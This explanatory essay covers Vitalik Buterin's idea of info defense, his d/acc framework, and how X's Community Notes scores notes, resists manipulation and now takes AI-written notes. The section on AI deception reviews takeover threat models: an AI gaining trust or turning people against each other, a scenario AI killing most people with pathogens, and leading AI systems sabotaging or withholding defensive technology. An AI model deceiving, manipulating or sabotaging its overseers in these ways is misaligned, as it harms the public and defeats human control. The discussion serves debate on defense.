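# Info defense: Vitalik Buterin's case for decentralized tools against misinformation

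## What info defense means and where it fits in d/acc

Info defense is technology that helps people resist misinformation, scams and manipulation when reasonable people may disagree about who is deceiving whom. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, which lists it as one of four areas of defensive technology that he wants people to build faster. His main examples are Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to each other's posts, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probability estimates.

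Buterin was 19 when he created Ethereum, a blockchain that Fortune (2023) ranked as the second most valuable in the world. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain with no single operator in charge. His essay of about 10,000 words answered a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier. Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology, to be built through markets and capitalism, and attacked what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. A loose movement called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, similarly held that technological progress does so much good that people should speed it up. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, counted Andreessen as part of e/acc and contrasted it with effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI. It attributed the leadership fight at the AI company OpenAI, in the same month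 as Buterin's essay, to the split between the two movements.

Buterin agreed with parts of e/acc. He thought regulators had cost lives by delaying Covid tests and malaria vaccines, and he was uneasy about slowing technology in general. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead to the right technologies. He gave the example of the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to act. He was just as wary of plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme and opaque power, and cited OpenAI's five-member board, which had just tried and failed to fire the chief executive. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up the technologies that favor defense and spread power. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

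This idea rests on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy a technology makes it to attack compared with how easy it makes it to defend. Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to. When defense is easy, fewer people die and less wealth is destroyed. He also claims that free and open government survives better where conquest is hard. Switzerland was protected by its mountains, while the Eurasian steppe had no such barrier. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that life on the steppe bred a mindset of conquer or be conquered.

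These are illustrations, and they concern geography more than technology. Castles are a counterexample, since they favored the defender and helped feudal lords stay in power. Buterin (2025) conceded this in passing in *d/acc*, his follow-up a year later, where he says he wants defense as in Switzerland, not as in medieval feudalism with its lords and castles. So defense alone will not produce the politics he wants, and the tools also have to work without a central authority.

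### Four kinds of defense

Buterin's fourfold division first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits, then splits the world of atoms by scale. Physical defense covers the large scale. It includes military defense, but Buterin cares more about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. Bio defense covers the small scale, where he wants filtered indoor air, among other things. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined a pathogen whose carriers each infect 18 others and guessed that clean air might cut that number to nine or fewer.

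Scale isn't a useful way to classify defenses for software and speech, so Buterin divides the world of bits by asking "how hard is it to agree, in principle, who the attacker is?" He uses the term cyber defense for cases where agreement is easy. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a person show she is a citizen of some country without revealing which citizen she is. He uses info defense for cases where agreement is hard, and the standard example is Community Notes. He told 80,000 Hours that the distinction might be unique to him.

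The two criteria are an odd pair because the border between cyber and info defense can move when people change their minds, while the size of a virus doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

### Where the line holds and where it bends

Protecting the secret key to someone's crypto wallet, the software that controls a person's cryptocurrency, from theft is a clear example of cyber defense. Everyone agrees that whoever steals the key is the attacker, even if nobody ever learns the thief's name. That agreement is enough because the words "in principle" refer to roles, not identities.

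A denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with traffic so that ordinary visitors cannot get in, is a similar case. Buterin says it is easy to agree that the attacker is malicious and not morally the same as a regular reader. Telling the two apart in practice is much harder. People who use a VPN to hide their location, or who connect from a country that website owners distrust, spend a lot of time clicking on pictures of fire hydrants to prove they are human. Buterin's remedy is a zero-knowledge proof that the visitor is one unique person, so the site does not have to guess. Cyber defense can involve many misjudgments, but there is little dispute about what the correct judgment would be.

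Buterin places wallet warnings between the two categories. He writes that identifying a scam is less subjective than judging the rights and wrongs of a controversial event, but more subjective than telling a hacker from a legitimate user. The MetaMask wallet keeps a list of known scam sites and blocks them behind a large red warning. Rabby, another wallet, displays an alert when the user is about to send money to an unfamiliar address or use an application that few others have used, as Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours. It also simulates the transaction to show the likely result. Most of Rabby's alerts are plain facts about the transaction that users can judge for themselves, whereas someone else has to decide which sites go on a blocklist.

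Buterin wants such protection in every wallet, or even every browser, by default. Because an application may profit from exploiting its users, he thinks the protection should come from someone whose business depends on keeping those users satisfied for years, much as a defense lawyer works only for the client.

The essay leaves an apparent inconsistency unresolved. If a thief gets a wallet key by posing as customer support, everyone still agrees who the attacker is. Buterin's test would therefore make this a matter for cyber defense, yet he lists scams and fraud under info defense. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to consider when the judgment has to be made. People can easily agree after the money is gone, but a warning has to come earlier, when a fraudulent site may look like a merely strange one and reasonable people can disagree.

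The disagreement with Bitcoin maximalists, who hold that Bitcoin is the only legitimate cryptocurrency, never goes away. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that any of them would proudly call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer. A wallet whose blocklist followed their opinion would shut its users out of Ethereum altogether. Buterin has an obvious interest in this dispute, but the example raises a problem for everyone, including him, because the line between the categories depends on who counts as "reasonable". Someone who considers maximalists unreasonable can say that all reasonable people agree, and whether Ethereum is a scam then becomes no more contested than who robbed the wallet. The test offers no way to decide whose disagreement counts, and whoever does decide holds a good deal of the power that d/acc is supposed to spread around.

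Buterin's last awkward case is the claim that people confidently label as misinformation but that turns out to be true, and he says there are lots of these. He names none in the interview passage, but in the 2025 essay he complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Such cases weaken the test in a different way from the maximalist, because the problem is too much agreement. If nearly everyone had accepted the wrong view, the people repeating the right one would have looked like the agreed attackers, and a tool built with the confidence of cyber defense would have acted against them. Agreement about who the attacker is shows that a defense will be uncontroversial, but an uncontroversial defense can still be wrong about a question of fact for years.

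### Why info defense has to be collective

Buterin concludes that info defense is inherently more collective than cyber defense because its tools have to draw on a large and sophisticated group of people. A computer can check a digital signature by itself, and Buterin told 80,000 Hours that in cyber defense it is often possible to prove mathematically that a defense does what it should. No such proof can show whether an investment scheme is a Ponzi, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, or whether a war photograph shows what its caption claims, so people have to judge these from what they know or can find out. He suggests that something like Community Notes could come with the browser and cover the whole internet.

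That raises the question of which people, and how to weigh them against each other. Buterin looks for an answer that is credibly neutral, meaning anyone can see that the mechanism does not favor or discriminate against particular people. A secret formula might treat everyone alike, but outsiders would have no reason to trust it. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he praised Community Notes for its credible neutrality, since its algorithm is open to inspection and does not start from one group's idea of what is good and bad.

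Buterin's own experience gives some reason for caution about the collective part of info defense. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds projects around Ethereum by matching people's donations. He noticed that donors could signal that a project did good but not that it did harm, so for the fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which would let a donor pay a dollar to reduce a project's funding. Lots of people hated the idea. Buterin saw this as a small example of a general pattern: decentralized groups respond to bad things much less reliably than to good ones, with mob justice as the familiar extreme. Info defense depends largely on that less reliable kind of response, because crowds have to mark statements as false and sellers as frauds.

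### Tools that repel no attacker

Buterin then admits that one could justly accuse him of "shoehorning". Defense means protecting well-meaning people from badly intentioned ones or from nature, but some of the tools he likes help well-meaning people agree with each other instead.

Polis is the clearest example of a tool with uses beyond defense. Participants in its online consultations vote on one another's short statements, and the software looks for statements that win support from groups who otherwise disagree. Buterin notes that its algorithm resembles that of Community Notes and came earlier. But a town can use Polis to discuss its bus routes without facing any attack. The use Buterin had in mind was gauging opinion in the Ethereum community. When the community fought over several changes in 2016 and 2017, it relied partly on Carbonvote, a poll that weighted votes by holdings of Ethereum's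 currency, so a few rich holders dominated the result. He thought newer tools could do much better by drawing on several signs of membership in the community, and he was content to call that democracy acceleration instead of defense.

The label "defense" matters because Buterin's argument depends on it. He favors defensive technology because it prevents harm and removes the need for a strong protector. A tool that helps a community make up its mind may be just as valuable, but those reasons don't show that it is.

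In January 2025, Buterin wrote that the positive parts of his vision had felt disconnected from the d/acc argument, so he added an axis to the chart, running from "survive" to "thrive". Every domain now has tools for surviving danger and tools for making life better, and he argues that the two kinds come from closely related ideas. Solar panels and batteries, for example, make a country harder to cripple and also supply cheap, clean energy. Among social tools, he pairs Community Notes, built for highly adversarial settings, with Polis, built for reasonably cooperative ones.

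This is a fair answer to the charge of shoehorning, since Polis can belong in d/acc without being presented as a defensive tool. It also makes the category looser. Buterin listed prediction markets under info defense in 2023. In 2025, he remembered them as grouped with Polis among the "progressive" tools, and a few paragraphs later he called them valuable in both friendly and hostile settings. The new axis seems to describe the situation in which people use a tool more than the tool itself. The name has also varied somewhat, and the listing for Buterin's talk *The d/acc Vision* (2024), given at an Ethereum conference, has "public epistemics" where one would expect "info defense".

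Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026) contains a related idea. It replies to the writer Scott Alexander, who had defended a plan for safety-minded AI companies to race ahead of their rivals. Judging by the summary in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), most of its remedies are familiar from d/acc: distributed defenses, cryptographic checks, and no single company in control. But Buterin opens with Alexander's older argument that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon", stronger in the hands of people who are right, while rhetoric works equally well for anyone. That is close to an offense-defense balance for arguments. It would suggest a simpler goal for info defense than the attacker test does, which is to build whatever helps true claims more than false ones. Buterin does not draw that connection when he sets out the contrast, and he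 offers no new definition of info defense there.

Buterin quotes a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin block size war, a long fight over how much data each block of transactions should hold. The podcast describes it as a collision between two ideals that were both right, and Buterin wonders whether the average human conflict is like this. If so, many of the disputes that fall under info defense have no attacker, and Polis is more central to the category than he allowed in 2023.

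## The argument for defense without an authority on truth

Buterin never sets out his case for info defense as a formal argument, but his essays and interviews contain one. It runs roughly like this:

1. Deception does enough harm that people have to defend themselves against it.
2. The usual defenses presume an authority that knows what is true.
3. Such authorities make serious mistakes, or the wrong people gain control of them.
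4. Tools can pool many people's judgment without such an authority.
5. Societies that are easy to defend stay freer.

Buterin concludes that people should build decentralized tools against misinformation. The claim about freedom is an additional reason to build them, since they might be worth having even if they had no effect on politics.

### Putting up with deception

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that defending against scams and misinformation is obviously necessary. The claim is hard to dispute for scams, and he mentioned recent attempts that the Rabby wallet had caught. For speech in general, the main alternative to defense is tolerance, and Buterin made a good case for it himself in 2023. He wrote that a remark or a lifestyle can cause real pain, perhaps worse than a punch, but that trying to agree on which offenses justify action can still be worse than tolerating some "weirdos and jerks".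 He recommends defensive technology where tolerance is unrealistic, but gives no rule for recognizing those cases.

The size of the threat matters because would-be censors also base their case on the harm of misinformation. Exaggerating that harm helps them at least as much as it helps people who build tools against it.

### Censorship or tools

Buterin objects that the traditional remedies assume an authority that knows what is true and good and enforces its view on everyone else. But an institution can judge what is true without enforcing its judgment. A professional fact-checker publishes a verdict that readers are free to ignore, and a platform that labels a post as disputed leaves the post up. A court has coercive power, but in a false advertising case it rules on one claim after hearing both sides, and the loser can usually appeal. Much of what societies already do about deception is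 therefore neither censorship nor a decentralized tool.

These remedies can turn into enforcement, for instance when a platform hides whatever its fact-checkers reject. The problem then is that the platform hides posts, which would be just as troubling if it acted on a crowd's verdict.

Buterin does not hold strictly to the premise that info defense should work without an authority on truth. In January 2025, he cited Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a way to encourage info defense. He likes liability because it gives people throughout the economy a reason to adopt defenses, although he warns against applying it everywhere, since small innovators benefit from not having to fear lawsuits. But someone has to rule that an advertisement was false before anyone can be held liable for it, so he is accepting an authority on truth in this case. He had also observed in 2023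 that even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about harmful conduct to a central board.

The premise is easier to defend if it applies only to a standing authority whose verdicts cover every subject, bind everyone and are hard to contest. Courts and fact-checkers can then work alongside decentralized tools, and the question becomes which does a given job better.

Buterin thinks people answer that question differently because they favor political stories whose heroes resemble themselves, so legal academics look to policymakers and software developers look to better software. He told 80,000 Hours that the last few people he had seen defending strong internet censorship in the mainstream media were all academics, and joked that this sample of three confirmed his theory. Buterin is a software developer, so the theory applies to him too. He may still be right, but his possible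 bias is a reason to check whether a law would work before writing a program.

### When authorities get it wrong

Buterin's main example of a mistaken authority is the World Health Organization, which was slow to recognize that Covid is airborne. He blames "centralized epistemology", meaning that too many people relied on one center to decide what was true. The mistake mattered because the way a disease spreads determines which precautions help, and people who thought the air was safe had little reason to filter it. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that almost all Covid transmission happens through the air, and that filtering could remove virus particles from a room in about a minute instead of an hour.

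One failure doesn't show that a decentralized process would have done better. Buterin does not compare the two on the same question at the same time, and crowds also produced plenty of false claims about Covid. He also chose the example with hindsight, and a defender of public health agencies could choose examples that favor them.

A better argument is that a central authority's mistakes are harder to correct. When everyone defers to one body, they all adopt its errors. Several independent judges are less likely to make the same mistake together, and those who avoid it can alert the rest. This works only if the judges are independent, and people on a social network often aren't, because they copy each other.

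An authority on truth could also be captured. Buterin raised this worry with 80,000 Hours about a global body strong enough to pause AI. Once such power exists, he said, many people will try to seize it for partisan ends. He suggested imagining that the power goes to a major government picked at random, perhaps American, Russian or Chinese. The same exercise works for an authority on truth, since few people would let a randomly chosen government decide for them what is true.

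How much people trust authority also depends on where they come from. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, attributed his fairly high trust to growing up in Australia, where the government mostly worked. Buterin replied that he was from "Mother Russia". Neither is likely to argue the other out of a view formed by experience, which is a reason to want tools both could accept.

### Pooling judgment

A tool with no authority on truth still needs someone to run it. According to Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter's Community Notes*, Buterin conceded that users who dislike how Community Notes works cannot view the same content through a different algorithm. He still thought it was the closest that very large applications would come to decentralization within a couple of years. The operator of such a system decides whose agreement counts but doesn't rule on individual claims. This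 gives the operator less power than an authority on truth would have, and published code makes abuse of that power easier to spot.

Pooled judgment also requires participants to be real people who act independently. Quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, gives more matching money to projects with many donors. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that under the original formula, two donors who collude and put in enough money can take nearly the whole matching pool.

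Buterin's fix limits how much matching money any pair of donors can generate. An attacker with *k* accounts controls *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair can generate at most *c* dollars, the attacker can extract at most *ck*(*k* − 1)/2 dollars from them. The possible loss therefore grows with the square of the number of accounts.

This limits the damage without making the attack unprofitable. Buterin imagined someone paying villagers in Ghana $35 each for their accounts with Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes to verify that each is a unique person. With a cap of one dollar per pair, 71 accounts would cost $2,485 and could bring in at most the same amount. Two hundred accounts would cost $7,000 and could bring in up to $19,900. Buterin wants researchers to work out similar limits for other social tools, including Community Notes. Designers could then say how many bought accounts would change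 a result, although the harm from a misleading note is harder to express in dollars.

### Mountains and freedom

Besides Switzerland, Buterin cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, as an example of a defensible society. He credits the mountains with much of the independence of its stateless peoples, whom James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. The comparison with information is weak because mountains protect people by keeping outsiders away, while info defense depends on strangers forming a judgment together.

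Buterin also draws on Sarah Paine's theory that sea powers tend to be more open and democratic than land powers, and he cited the British Empire as an example when speaking to 80,000 Hours. But Britain's experience suggests that a country safe at home can use that safety to conquer other people.

The 2023 essay makes a better argument, one that doesn't depend on geography. Buterin writes that the better our tools for blocking people, detecting scams and identifying misinformation, "the less we have to fight over censorship". Similarly, faster vaccines reduce the pressure to punish people who spread disease. On this view, people demand less coercion when they are better protected. The claim is plausible, and someone could test it by checking whether support for censorship falls where the tools work well.

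### When the deceiver is an AI

In January 2025, Buterin applied d/acc to the fear that an AI might take over the world. Such an AI could hack computers, which calls for cyber defense, or create a "super-plague", which calls for bio defense. It could also convince people to trust it or to distrust each other, which calls for info defense. A tool that makes everyone more suspicious would help against an AI that tries to gain people's trust, but it could make things worse if the AI tries to turn people against each other.

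Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, tested the idea against a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control and kills most people in 2030 with engineered pathogens. Buterin expects slower progress but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate infection alerts by 3 and a modest immune boost by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

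However, Buterin says these defenses would fail if Consensus-1 controlled public information so thoroughly that nobody wanted to do the work. Info defense therefore matters for stopping plagues as well as countering misinformation.

Buterin proposes two protections against a superhumanly persuasive AI. One is an information ecosystem in which no single platform reaches everyone. The other is an AI assistant that runs on the user's device and is explicitly loyal to that user. It would help the user analyze what the persuasive AI says, and would be only slightly less intelligent than that AI. He points to Taiwan's Message Checker, an app that runs its scans on the phone itself, and shows examples of checks on links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors.

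Wiblin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people might need such help because their flaws can't be fixed almost at once, the way programmers can patch software. Buterin answered that machines should protect people as part of the interface through which people see the world.

An assistant that tells its owner what to believe is an authority on truth for that person. If millions of people use the same model, they will all be exposed to the same mistakes, as they would be with a central agency. Running the model locally stops its maker from quietly changing it later, but the maker could already have trained a bias into it. Buterin's argument against central authorities therefore also supports using several assistants from different makers.

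Manipulation is also broader than false claims. A flattering chatbot, an addictive feed or a careful selection of true facts can change what someone does without a single false statement. Buterin says an assistant should also counter "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users. But the checks he shows in Message Checker concern links, addresses and rumors, and it is much harder to specify when ordinary persuasion becomes manipulation.

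### Whether defense can keep up

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work in cryptography, thinks this difficulty favors the attacker. He argues that manipulating a person is a fairly straightforward optimization problem, while teaching an AI to protect someone from manipulation seems much harder. The attacker can measure whether the target bought the product or changed her vote, but the defender first needs to know which influences to block.

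Dai's wider objection, which Wiblin put to Buterin on 80,000 Hours, is that AI will speed up research in many fields at once. If even one favors offense, that could be enough to cause extinction or massively destabilize the world. Buterin replied that strength in some fields can compensate for weakness in others. Cannons made castles useless, but he doubts that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago.

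One listener objected that good cyber defense doesn't stop a biological weapon, and that nuclear weapons make modern warfare heavily favor offense. Whether the first objection holds depends on whether an attacker can cause disaster by beating any one defense or has to beat each of them in turn. Suppose defenses against hacking, plague and persuasion each work with 90% probability, independently. If any one failure is enough for disaster, people are safe 73% of the time, and perfecting one defense raises that to only 81%. If the attacker has to beat all three, the risk of disaster is one in a thousand.

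Buterin's reply needs something closer to the second case, but his later account of plague defense resembles the first. That defense requires local control of physical security, computers that resist hacking and a public that still wants to defend itself, all at once. Buterin's other answer is deterrence. An AI that already has a powerful position to lose might not attack if there is a high probability that the attack would partly fail.

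Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubted that loyal assistants would exist in time. In *AI 2027*'s bad ending, the leading company never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and by the time outsiders might manage it, the strongest AI could be sabotaging them. He agreed with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when there is a choice, but said that sometimes there isn't. He noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armor for everyone isn't feasible. Buterin had used the same example in 2023 to concede that defensive technology doesn't suit every field.

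In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued that the defensive technology would itself come from AI. If the best systems were allied against humanity, they could fail to produce the technology that might stop them, or produce poor versions of it. Having many companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, and suggested that human experts could draw up their own list of promising defenses and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo thought that people would disagree about what the omission meant and would not act on it.

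Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, but he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. His general point was that a defense can be possible and obviously needed without anyone building it beforehand.

The objection Buterin found most compelling also concerns time. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technology will not be enough, and governments will have to slow down the dangerous kind. In January 2025 he accepted much of this and favored trying legal liability first. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every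 week. He called these measures stopgaps, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what requires a supercomputer today.

By July, Buterin also acknowledged that getting everyone to adopt info defense would be very difficult on the scenario's schedule. He suggested that it might be enough to equip the people who make crucial decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at some companies. That goal is more realistic, but it leaves everyone else dependent on the judgment of a small, well-protected group.

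## Community Notes: how it works and how well

Buterin's argument depends on a tool that pools people's judgment without an authority deciding what is true, and Community Notes is his favorite example. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, before Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X. Buterin reviewed the system in August 2023 in *What do I think about Community Notes?*, and researchers have since tested much of what he wrote.

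### From draft to display

To join, people need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). New contributors start by rating other people's notes, which earns them the right to write their own. A note is usually a sentence or two with links to sources, and at first only other contributors can see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

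An algorithm then decides whether the note appears under the post for everyone. Miller, Baxter and colleagues explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note effectively needs ten ratings to qualify. They all work on Community Notes for its owner, SpaceXAI. Notes without a clear result stay in a category called Needs More Ratings, and a note's status locks after two weeks. The post stays up whether or not the note appears. X says that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them.

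### How the algorithm scores a note

A simple vote would let the larger camp decide what appears. Community Notes instead uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards notes approved by people who usually disagree. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* like this:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

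Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, define the terms:

- μ is the average rating across all users and notes.
- *i*ᵤ is the user's intercept, which measures how generous that user is compared with everyone else.
- *i*ₙ is the note's intercept. Buterin calls it the helpfulness score, and it largely decides whether the note appears.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on the main axis of disagreement. Buterin calls these numbers polarity. Their product raises the predicted rating when user and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

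The algorithm finds the values that bring its predicted ratings closest to the real ones. The resulting axis mostly matches politics, even though no one labels users as left or right.

Suppose μ and every user's intercept are zero, and 80 raters have polarity +1 while 20 have polarity −1. Note A's ratings average 0.7 within each group. Note B gets 1 from each of the 80 and 0 from each of the 20. B has the higher overall average, 0.8 against 0.7.

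For note A, fitting the first group requires *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.7 and fitting the second requires *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.7, so the intercept is 0.7 and the polarity is 0. For note B, the same two expressions equal 1 and 0, so the intercept and the polarity are both 0.5. Note A therefore has the higher intercept. If B's supporters outnumbered its critics by 99 to 1, its average rating would rise to 0.99 but its intercept would still be 0.5. In this example, the intercept is the rating the model would predict from someone exactly midway between the two groups.

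The real system adds regularization, a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero. The penalty is heavier for intercepts than for polarities, so the model explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before using the intercepts, as the explainer *Community Notes by X* points out. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that regularization also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

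A simplified calculation that ignores polarity shows why. Suppose *n* people all give a note the rating *r*. The model chooses the intercept *i* that minimizes *n*(*r* − *i*)² + *Ki*², where *K* is the strength of the penalty, so *i* = *nr*/(*n* + *K*). If *r* is 0.7 and *K* is 10, ten ratings give a score of 0.35 and a hundred give 0.64, although the individual ratings are the same.

Buterin described a display threshold of 0.40 in 2023, and Selvam and colleagues still give that as the typical value. The scores of notes A and B aren't comparable with this threshold, because the example set μ to zero and left out the penalty. The basic rule also requires a polarity between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). X has added further checks. For example, a note needs at least four helpful ratings from each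 side of the axis, and X recalculates its score without the most active 0.1% of raters.

### Buterin's review

Buterin tried the algorithm on ratings he had made up. Good notes scored 0.30 on average, while notes with equally good ratings but more polarizing content scored 0.22. The absolute numbers depend on his invented data, but the algorithm scored the more polarizing notes lower, as its designers intended.

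He also used the public code and ratings to audit the removal of a note on a Chinese official's post, the sort of event that makes people suspect interference. Few other moderation systems let outsiders audit a decision this way.

Buterin's main complaint was that the algorithm is too complex for its neutrality to be fully credible. Most users can't judge a model with several layers of corrections, even if they are free to download it. Judging it has probably become harder since 2023, because each new defense against abuse adds another rule. In *Community Notes*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Baxter (2024) more modestly said the mechanism "aims to be credibly neutral".

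### What happens after a note appears

A study by Matthew Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, examined notes about Covid vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. That is a good result on a subject where Buterin accuses a central authority of serious error, but the study doesn't cover false claims that never got a note.

Notes also seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites an early study on X in which displaying a note reduced reposts by up to 34%. Miller and colleagues cite later studies by Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell 46% after a note appeared, and by Chuai and colleagues, who found that spread fell 62% and the odds of the author deleting the post rose 103%.

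Nobody can observe how a noted post would have spread without its note, so these estimates depend on what the post is compared with. One method builds a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of posts without notes that matches the noted post's spread until the note appears. The difference between the two after that point is the estimated effect, and researchers have found such a difference in both views and reposts.

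Other findings are less encouraging. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate analysis by Chuai and colleagues, which found that Community Notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. An older study found that users gained followers and likes after receiving a note. These results could be compatible with the more encouraging ones if notes work once people see them but usually come too late to change a post's total reach. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most posts are past their peak.

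Notes have little effect on people who post misinformation. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* found that these users don't lose followers. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in their misleading posts after a correction, though their later posts got fewer replies, most clearly in the first week. This fits Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over pursuing attackers, but it means contributors have to answer each new falsehood separately.

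### Most notes never appear

In January 2025, the database held 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues counted 7.9% as helpful, 4.0% as not helpful, and 88.1% as still undecided. Yet about 60% of all individual ratings were "helpful". Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes shown to the public peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and fell to 8.2% by May 2025. They also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed one.

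This objection dates back to the time of Buterin's review. Poynter (2023) reported that 60% of the most-rated notes were not public, and quoted Alex Mahadevan as concluding that crowdsourced fact-checking in this style was "essentially non-existent". Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, added that the company used to apply its own labels as well but now relied entirely on the crowd.

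Buterin replied that wrongful notes are worse than missing ones. Adapting the legal maxim about guilty people going free, he said he would rather let ten misleading posts go without a note than have one post receive an unfair note. This makes practical sense because people in both camps have to trust the notes, and a few unfair ones could undermine that trust. Borenstein and colleagues cite evidence that people across the political spectrum trust notes more than bare warning flags.

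The comparison with criminal law is weaker than it looks, though. Courts need a high standard of proof because they can imprison people. A note calls for less caution because the post stays up and its author loses few or no followers.

Many notes also seem to fail because they get too few ratings, which has nothing to do with fairness. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes in Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings, too few to have a real chance. Truong and colleagues ran X's public code on simulated ratings of notes whose true quality they had set in advance. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as on X, it suppressed more than 40% in every condition they tried. The two setups differed in other ways too, but this suggests that many notes are missing for lack of ratings, and Buterin's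 reply does not justify those losses.

The simulated system also displayed some notes it should have withheld. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those displayed failed the researchers' standard for a helpful note. That was an extreme case, and helpfulness in the simulation was a number the researchers assigned, so the finding doesn't contradict the 97% accuracy of real vaccine notes. But it shows that suppressing many notes doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good.

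The requirement for agreement causes a more basic problem on contested subjects. If a false claim divides people along the main political axis, a correct note about it will tend to divide them too, and the algorithm will treat support for the note as partisan. Info defense is meant for these disputes. Community Notes can help when a good source settles the disagreement, but it shows no note when the disagreement persists.

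### Organized raters

A bridging algorithm is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, since buying a thousand similar accounts doesn't produce agreement between opponents, but it can still be manipulated. In simulations, Truong and colleagues found that bad raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could block helpful notes that they targeted. Selvam and colleagues showed that a coordinated group can also fake agreement to push a poor note over the threshold.

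Selvam's team included X staff, and X added a safeguard in response to the findings before the team published them. The safeguard recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X solicited from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the overall score. Both studies tested the algorithm offline, so they show what organized raters could do, but not how often anyone does it. Open code would help an attacker, but it also let outside researchers find the weakness, which is a good argument for keeping the code open.

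### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. Humans still rate every note, and the programs face stricter entry rules than people do. A new program must pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before raters see any of its work. After that, its daily limit depends on its net success rate. A program at 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20% can submit 500.

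By June 2026, SpaceXAI's own AI writer, Community Writer, which uses the company's Grok models, was producing 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached the public, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. It keeps its share of ratings low partly by deleting its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. Humans and AI together produced 86% more helpful notes per day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI, so humans and AI each cover posts that the other misses.

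These are the company's figures, but independent work supports the claim that AI can write good notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

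Even so, X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. Average scores were almost equal, at 0.25 for the AI notes and 0.24 for the human ones, but the regularization penalty probably reduced the AI's measured advantage, because it affects notes with few ratings more. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

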